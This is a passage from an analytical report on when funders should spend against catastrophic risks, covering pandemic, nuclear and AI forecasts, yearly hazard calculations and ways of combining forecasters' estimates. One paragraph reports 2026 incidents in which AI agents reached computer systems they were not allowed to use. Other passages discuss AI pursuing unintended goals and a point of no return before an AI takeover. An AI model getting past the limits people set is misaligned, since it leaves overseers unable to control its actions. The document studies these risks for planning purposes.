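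How much cheaper defences would have to become to justify waiting depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that the risk jumps in 2037, that a defence takes ten years to build and then lasts, and that doubling the spending doubles the protection. A funder can start in 2027 and be ready for the jump, or start in 2037 and be ready in 2047.

| Danger ends in | Dangerous years covered by a 2027 start | By a 2037 start | Yearly growth in what a dollar buys that would justify waiting |
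|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 13 | 3 | 16% |
| 2070 | 33 | 23 | 3.7% |
| 2100 | 63 | 53 | 1.7% |

Fairly modest technical progress or investment returns would make up for the lost decade if the danger lasts until 2100, but almost certainly not if it passes by 2050. Both groups forecast the highest risk between 2030 and 2050, which favours an early start. Clancy calls this weak evidence because the differences between periods are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and only 14 of the forecasters were biosecurity experts.

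The calculation also overstates the case for waiting, because returns diminish in practice and no amount of money spent in 2037 can protect anyone before 2047. The case for waiting is strongest for equipment that is quick to install and getting cheaper fast, and for drugs that would expire before anyone needed them. It is much weaker for factories, trained staff and ventilation in public buildings, where most of the delay comes from construction and hiring.

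## Advanced AI

Clancy's model of engineered pandemics has a date on which the risk jumps. Most discussion of advanced AI is also about such a date. People disagree about when AI will outperform human experts, and many of them expect the danger to be greatest around then. To decide when to spend, a funder has to convert a forecast of that date into a hazard for each year.

### From an arrival date to a yearly hazard

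Let f(t) be the chance, as seen from today, that the dangerous kind of AI arrives in year t. Let p be the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe, and s(t) the yearly risk from AI systems already in use. The hazard is then roughly

h(t) = p × f(t) + s(t)

This works well when p is small. For larger p, the first term has to be divided by 1 − p × F(t), where F(t) is the chance that AI has arrived by time t, because a hazard is the risk only in worlds that have not yet had a catastrophe.

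The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives arrival dates to which this can be applied. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

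The dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that AGI arrives this century. After accounting for the 80% chance that it does, the experts' figures give a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The table below combines the experts' medians as if they were one person's estimates. For illustration, it sets p at 10% and s(t) at zero.

| Years | Chance of arrival in the period | Per year, as seen from today | Per year, if AGI has not yet arrived | Yearly hazard of catastrophe |
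|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 20% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.16% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.19% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.14% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.06% |

The hazard from AGI changes little before 2065, peaking in the 2040s. If AGI has not arrived by the 2050s, its estimated chance of arriving in any given year is slightly higher than before. The hazard is still lower than in the 2040s, because in many possible futures AGI has already arrived safely and this danger is over.

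Under a forecast that gives a 50% chance of AGI arriving in 2027, the same p implies a hazard of 5% for that year, about thirty times the panel's figure. Even a funder who gives this forecast a weight of only 10%, and the panel's forecast a weight of 90%, should put the hazard for 2027 at about 0.6%, four times what the panel's forecast alone implies.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Some serious forecasts are that early. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* and forecasts several milestones on the way to AI that outperforms people at everything. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts dates for an "automated coder". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts dates for two more advanced systems.

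| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027 |
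| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures forecasts from November are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development much. An unconditional forecast would be later, since companies or governments might slow it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people then checked. According to the report, estimates for "weak" and "strong" AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, amid a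 series of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI, not all of which had passed independent checks.

Other company statements describe the present more than they predict a date. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected this to speed up the company's progress over the next twelve months. Companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that their leaders had recently been only a little too optimistic. Experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress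 than occurred.

### Why the dates keep moving

The AI Futures forecasts have moved later and then earlier. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group moved its dates later at the end of December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and put his forecast at around 2030. By April he had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

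The April revision relied mainly on task horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's 80% horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing new models and METR's updated measurements, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

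In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 5.5 months after that, it would reach three working years of 2,000 hours each in mid-2031. If it doubled every four months and only had to reach one working year, it would get there in mid-2029. Most of the two-year difference comes from the faster doubling. For the horizon to reach one working year by mid-2028, it would have to double in less than three months on average, so even Kokotajlo's faster trend would have to speed up further on this measure.

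The forecasters themselves have doubts about this method. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether growth in the horizon will accelerate. The group therefore added two other kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and how fast those companies' revenue is growing. Its forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

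A single investigation by METR then moved them much further. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but were also very unsure of that number.

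Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then extended the new trend in several ways, most of which gave a date in 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, though one simple extrapolation gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same data about one company. Lifland and colleagues also said they had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors.

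Few outsiders can check the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

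METR itself listed reasons the estimate could be wrong, Infobae reports. The index of progress covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow earlier. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

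The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that AI Futures overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In his view, the report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying, so people who made large revisions in November should have made them months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he adds that the acceleration is hard to see in public models, and that someone who looks only at those can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that companies have not released, so a funder who watches public benchmarks may learn about it late.

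### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Median forecasts for advanced AI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. In the previous year's survey, the median answers to the same questions were 2060 and 2164. Rewording a single definition can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

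However, definitions cannot explain why AI Futures expects a much earlier date than the expert panel. AI Futures forecasts AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on most tasks. If the two groups agreed about the pace of progress, AI Futures should give the later date. The panel also requires that AGI be a commercial product at a limited cost and that most of its members agree it exists, but those conditions would hardly add twenty years.

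Some of the gap is probably due to the panel answering six months before METR's report. The institute's experts were already moving in the same direction, giving higher probabilities than the previous summer that AI would be among the most important technologies in history by 2040. Superforecasters had raised theirs by more. The median expert also predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, which Mythos nearly reached before the survey closed.

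The remaining disagreement is about how far current trends will go. Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A funder has to give some probability to both early and late dates for advanced AI, because choosing the best definition cannot settle this disagreement.

### The chance that it goes badly

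There is even less evidence for p than for the arrival date. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, argues against using such numbers at all. It says they are guesses, because no tested model or method produces them, and that people trust them too much because most other probabilities they meet have a sounder basis. It adds that a government must be able to explain its reasons for restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do this by citing a forecaster's unexplained number.

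This objection is strong against a law whose justification depends on the risk being 10% rather than 1%. It matters less for a donor choosing when to spend. If p is the same whenever AI arrives, halving it halves the first term of the hazard in every year without changing that term's shape over time, so the best division of an AI budget between years stays about the same. The donor still needs some view of p to decide how much to spend on AI rather than nuclear weapons or pandemics.

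But p may well depend on when AGI arrives. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals people intend, and thezvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well. Suppose that p is 20% if AGI arrives before 2040 and 10% if it arrives later. On the panel's dates, 40% of the century's risk would then fall before 2040, compared with 25% if p were the same for every arrival date.

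### Risk from systems already in use

AI can also cause a catastrophe before it reaches any of these milestones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

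For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights or democracy on the scale of a civilisation. They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption of "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. Their average probabilities of catastrophic harm included:

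| AI risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With further measures, only five remained above 10%, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment, but all 24 stayed at or above 5%.

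Adding these numbers up would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would make the chance of at least one catastrophe 71%. But an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If most of the risks describe the same few events, the chance of at least one catastrophe with pragmatic measures might not be much above 12%.

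The figures are also a poor guide to existential risk. A loss of $100 billion is far from the end of humanity, and forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, according to the study. The survey participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and those who volunteer may be unusually worried.

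A funder also cannot use the study's probabilities as s(t), because they include harm from systems that do not exist yet, and she would count part of the arrival risk twice. More usefully, the experts thought modest measures would remove about 40–60% of the probability of each risk in the table. If they are right, some spending can do good before anybody knows when AGI will arrive. But each participant imagined their own set of measures, and the study did not cover cost or whether particular measures would work.

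In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached computer systems they were not supposed to use, which is more direct evidence that s(t) is above zero. In October, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The incidents show that current systems can get past the limits people set for them, but they are weak evidence of how often such a failure would kill a million people. A rising number of incidents could simply mean that companies are running more agents. Companies can also fix the weaknesses that incidents reveal, so s(t) could fall even as AI becomes more capable.

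### Danger that passes and danger that stays

Some of the danger from AI may end once people have safely established advanced systems. For example, if the main worry is that the first superhuman AI will pursue the wrong goals, solving that problem could remove most of the risk for good. This kind of danger is a transition risk, and an arrival date describes it well.

Other dangers are state risks that begin when the technology arrives and then continue. One participant in the Delphi study expected AI-related cyberattacks to be "a permanent fixture", and another thought that concentrated power might be the most persistent risk.

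The difference greatly affects when to spend. Suppose a funder can pay for protection that works from 2027, or invest the money and pay for protection that works from 2040. Suppose also that the lasting danger carries the same small hazard every year from its arrival until 2100, and that doubling the spending doubles the protection. The table shows how much protection the delay loses, and how fast the money's buying power would have to grow each year to make up for it.

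| | Danger passes after arrival | Danger stays until 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the expert panel's dates | 25% | 4% |
| Growth that would justify waiting | 2.2% a year | 0.3% a year |
| Loss if AI arrives at the end of 2027 | 100% | 17% |
| Growth that would justify waiting | None is enough | 1.4% a year |

There is a reasonable case for waiting to spend if the danger is lasting, even under the forecasts with the earliest arrival dates, because most of the dangerous years would still come after 2040. If the danger is temporary, whether to wait depends almost entirely on when it arrives.

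A long-lasting danger can also need an early response. One Delphi participant described the concentration of power as self-reinforcing, because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to capture its benefits. If so, a law that keeps power dispersed might be achievable before AGI and nearly impossible afterwards. The danger would continue after 2040, but the funder could do little to reduce it by then.

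The date of a catastrophe may therefore be a misleading deadline. thezvi distinguishes between the development of a powerful system, the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. These events could be months or years apart. If people lost the ability to prevent an AI disaster five years before it happened, a funder relying on an accurate forecast of a disaster in 2035 could miss the 2030 deadline for preventing it.

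## What forecasts of threats can tell a funder

Most published forecasts give either the probability that an event will happen by a certain date or the date by which that probability reaches 50%. A funder deciding when to spend needs the risk in each year. She can usually work this out from these forecasts, but only by making assumptions that the forecasters may not share.

### From a cumulative forecast to a yearly risk

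If a forecast gives a probability P of catastrophe over T years, and the hazard is constant, the yearly hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

If the risk is constant, the nuclear experts' median forecast of 5% over the 21 years to 2045 implies 0.24% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% implies 0.05%. But the 5% is also consistent with no risk until 2040 and then about 1% a year until 2045. In that case, temporary protection would be useless today but very valuable in 2040.

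People often miscalculate how risk accumulates over time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63% over a century. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Forecasters who think too little about the length of the period can also produce a false trend. A forecaster who answers 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% for twenty-five has implied that there is no risk between years ten and twenty-five.

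A forecast for several dates shows more about the trajectory. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that a particular threat would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median answers imply these yearly hazards:

| | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
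| AI: AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear: superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear: nuclear experts | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Both groups forecast a far higher AI hazard after 2030 than before, while the nuclear hazard stays roughly level. The AI experts put the AI risk for the whole century at 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.1%. But the experts placed 42% of their estimated risk before 2050 and the superforecasters 34% of theirs, so the groups disagreed much more about the size of the danger than about its timing.

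These paths are approximate. The institute took the median separately for each date, so a row may not match what any one person believed. Participants last revised their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Two forecasts with the same median

A median date doesn't show how likely a threat is to arrive soon, which is the probability that matters most for spending now. Suppose that at the start of 2027 two people both give a dangerous technology a 50% chance of arriving before 2040. One thinks it has a constant chance of about 5% a year of arriving, if it hasn't already. The other's forecast is a bell curve centred on the start of 2040, with a standard deviation of five years.

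| | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040s | 2050 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 15% | 35% | 21% | 29% |
| Bell curve | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |

A programme that protects people only until 2030 is worth about seven times as much under the first forecast as under the second. If the danger comes only at arrival, and returns are the same as in the fifty-year example, the best plan is to spend 15% of a temporary-protection budget before 2030 under the first forecast and 2% under the second.

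### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. A funder could combine these estimates using the median, the ordinary mean or the geometric mean of the odds. For the last, she would convert the probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
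|---|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts | 1% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Highest forecast rises from 20% to 50% | 1% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 1% | 5.3% | 0.4% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, while a single tiny forecast can greatly lower the geometric mean.

The benefit of protection is roughly proportional to the risk, so the mean is the right figure for a funder who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be correct. But if the 20% was a careless answer, using the mean lets that one answer triple the estimate.

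Tetlock and colleagues argue that the best way to combine forecasts depends on why people disagree. If forecasters have the same information but make random errors in turning it into probabilities, simple averaging is enough. Averaging works badly when each forecaster knows something different. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 1%, and each has separate evidence that raises her estimate to 3%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate about 9%, but the average of the two estimates is still 3%. More complex methods therefore account for how far each forecaster has moved from the base rate.

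Forecasts of dates need particular care when they are combined. If one person is nearly certain that AI will arrive in 2028 and another is nearly certain that it will arrive in 2052, the average of their dates is 2040, which neither believes. A forecast centered on 2040 would also imply almost no chance of arrival before 2030, whereas averaging their probabilities puts that chance at about 50%.

A full list of experts' best guesses still leaves out a lot of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

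### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts wrote down their forecasts and reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

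According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues write that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The format may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled hasty notes, teammates known only by usernames, and waits of more than a week for a reply.

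If the groups had disagreed mainly because they had different information, sharing it should have brought them closer together. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the groups differed in general outlook. A funder cannot remove that kind of disagreement by finding a better way to average the forecasts.

In a survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. This assumption raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how dangerous AGI would be, which affects how much to spend on reducing AI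 risk more than when to spend it.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

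Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because superforecasters outscored experts mainly by being better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group median was clearly more accurate than individual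 forecasts but did not beat the trend rule.

The biggest errors concerned AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

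Multiplying these together would favour the AI experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On average, the experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability, which is a fairer measure of how much more weight to give their views on the speed of AI.

Experts' forecasts about AI may deserve less credit than they seem to. People who generally expect technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI well but carbon capture badly. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

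More recent evidence on AI is mixed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert on its newer panel was probably still substantially underestimating progress. One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for AI's score on a very hard set of mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a test of cyber skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters also underestimated the growth of AI revenue in 2025.

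A funder can reasonably assume that older median forecasts put the arrival of AI somewhat too late. The errors that justify this assumption do not show that forecasters also underestimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about risk by 2100. The people most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes gave little evidence about which group was right about extinction.

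### How far ahead people can see

Very few studies have scored forecasts made decades in advance. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which countries would split or change their borders. Participants had given probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Each score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25.

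Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants. Their 10- and 25-year forecasts were also much more accurate than a rule that predicted no change. On borders, specialists had no advantage, with an error of 0.097 compared with 0.092 for other participants. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

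This is encouraging evidence that some long-range forecasts are useful, at least about things that change slowly and have known causes, but it comes from only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Because this scale rounds both 0.1% and 4% down to zero, it cannot test anyone's skill at forecasting existential risk.

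A funder may learn little about which forecasts of rare catastrophes are right, even by waiting decades. Williams and colleagues report that eleven nuclear experts in 1997 gave a median probability of 29% that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. Nobody did so in the first 25 years, but even if the risk was 0.7% a year, there was an 84% chance of that. If no nuclear catastrophe happens by 2045, the superforecasters, who put the risk at 1%, will have given that outcome a probability only 1.04 times as high as the experts, who put the risk at 5% (99% compared with 95%).

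### What a low number may leave out

People struggle to express very small probabilities. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already considered the subject. But Karger of the institute said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

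Such errors would not affect the best timing if they multiplied every year's risk by the same amount. But there is no reason to expect them to be so uniform, and the smallest estimates are the least trustworthy. For example, the superforecasters' AI hazard rises about thirtyfold after 2030 largely because they put the total risk for the earlier period at only 0.01%.

Forecasters also disagree about the starting estimate for an event that has never happened. In the tournament, some counted no nuclear catastrophes since 1945, while others counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two relevant events in 77 years. One team wrote that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some participants used the "rule of three", under which a yearly chance above 3/n is implausible after n years without an event. For 77 years, that limit is about 4% a year, which is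 far too high to help much in choosing between 0.05% and 0.24%.

A forecast may also be low because the forecaster expects people to act to reduce the danger. Some tournament participants gave low estimates for AI because they expected successful regulation or better safety research. If a forecaster gives 2% on the expectation that a programme will go ahead and halve the risk, the implied risk without the programme is 4%. A funder who halved the published 2% would credit the programme with reducing the risk by one percentage point instead of two.

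The correction is small if the forecasters think the measure is unlikely. The nuclear experts gave a 15% chance that the crisis communications network is adopted and cuts the risk by a quarter, so their 5% forecast corresponds to a risk of about 5.2% if nobody builds it. The correction could be much bigger for AI, because people may be assuming a large and growing effort.

Assuming mitigation can distort a forecast of the risk's timing as well as its total. If forecasters expect the hazard to fall after 2050 because funders will have paid for better defences by then, a funder who spends less because of that forecast could help prevent the fall. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their estimates would change under different policies or investments. A funder would benefit most from asking for estimates of the risk in each period with and without the programme she is considering.

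### Using forecasts to make a plan

A funder should first write down the probability that the danger arrives in each period and the probability that it never arrives. If a source gives only a median, she has to choose the rest of the distribution, and she should try more than one shape.

She can then check how badly each plan would do if a rival forecast turned out to be right. Suppose one credible forecast puts half of a threat's total risk before 2030 and another puts 2% there. With temporary protection and the same assumptions about returns as before, a poor division of the budget is equivalent to losing the following share of it:

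| Share of budget spent on protection before 2030 | Loss if the early forecast is right | Loss if the late forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | None |
| 26% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | None | 45% |

The middle plan, which uses the average of the two forecasts, is never the best, but it avoids the very large loss from relying on the late forecast when it is wrong. Some disagreements between forecasts will matter little. If the funder had to divide an AI budget between the years before and after 2050, using the tournament superforecasters' timing when the experts were right would cost her only about 1% of the budget.

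Finally, she should decide in advance when to revise the forecast and how to adjust the budget in response. A funder who had rebuilt her plan each time the AI Futures Project changed its dates might have cancelled early grants and then tried to restore them a few months later. Sarma and colleagues think that annual reviews would be too slow if AI could transform society before 2030, so she might review AI every three months and nuclear risk once a year. If a review raised her confidence in the early forecast from 50% to 70%, she would increase the share of the budget for protection before 2030 from 26% to about 36%.

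## Preparing for a danger that may come early

The plans so far divided one funder's budget as if nobody else were working on the problem. But others will have thirty more years to build defences against a danger that arrives in 2060 than against one that arrives in 2030. Cotton-Barratt argues that this is a reason to prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would suggest.

### Why an uncertain deadline favours early work

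The argument starts from uncertainty about when the danger will arrive. If it comes early, only people who are active now can do anything about it. They will have less time than people facing a later danger, and probably fewer colleagues, so they will get less done in total. Because the work has diminishing returns, an extra unit of it does more good when less has been done. An extra dollar spent preparing for early arrival therefore does more good if the danger comes early than an extra dollar spent preparing for late arrival does if it comes late.

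All else being equal, this favours starting direct work sooner and focusing on dangers that might arrive soon.

Diminishing returns are the least obvious step. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts such problems with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that people could estimate fairly well. Suppose a problem is solved once the world has spent some unknown amount on it, and that each tenfold range between $1 million and $1 trillion is equally likely to contain that amount. There are six such ranges, so every tenfold increase in spending adds a sixth to the chance of success. In general, if the limits are a and b, the chance that a total of x is enough is

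ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

and one more unit adds 1/x, divided by the constant ln(b/a).

The argument fails if the problem has a large known minimum cost. If any solution needs $1 billion of routine testing, and an early deadline leaves time for only $300 million of it, early spending achieves nothing in that scenario. The argument also weakens if governments and companies would spend enormous sums once the danger was obviously close, because total spending would then be large even with an early deadline.

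### Two models with opposite answers

Cotton-Barratt's first model compares extra work on two versions of the AI safety problem. In S, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and in L they have to do so 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a unit of work on either version is p, the probability of facing it, times the chance that one more unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r, where n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be and r is the total that people will have spent by the deadline. Dividing one value by the other gives

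v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In 2015, he asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the ratios. The last row of the table is for his second model.

| Ratio | Individual estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
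| Work done up to 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

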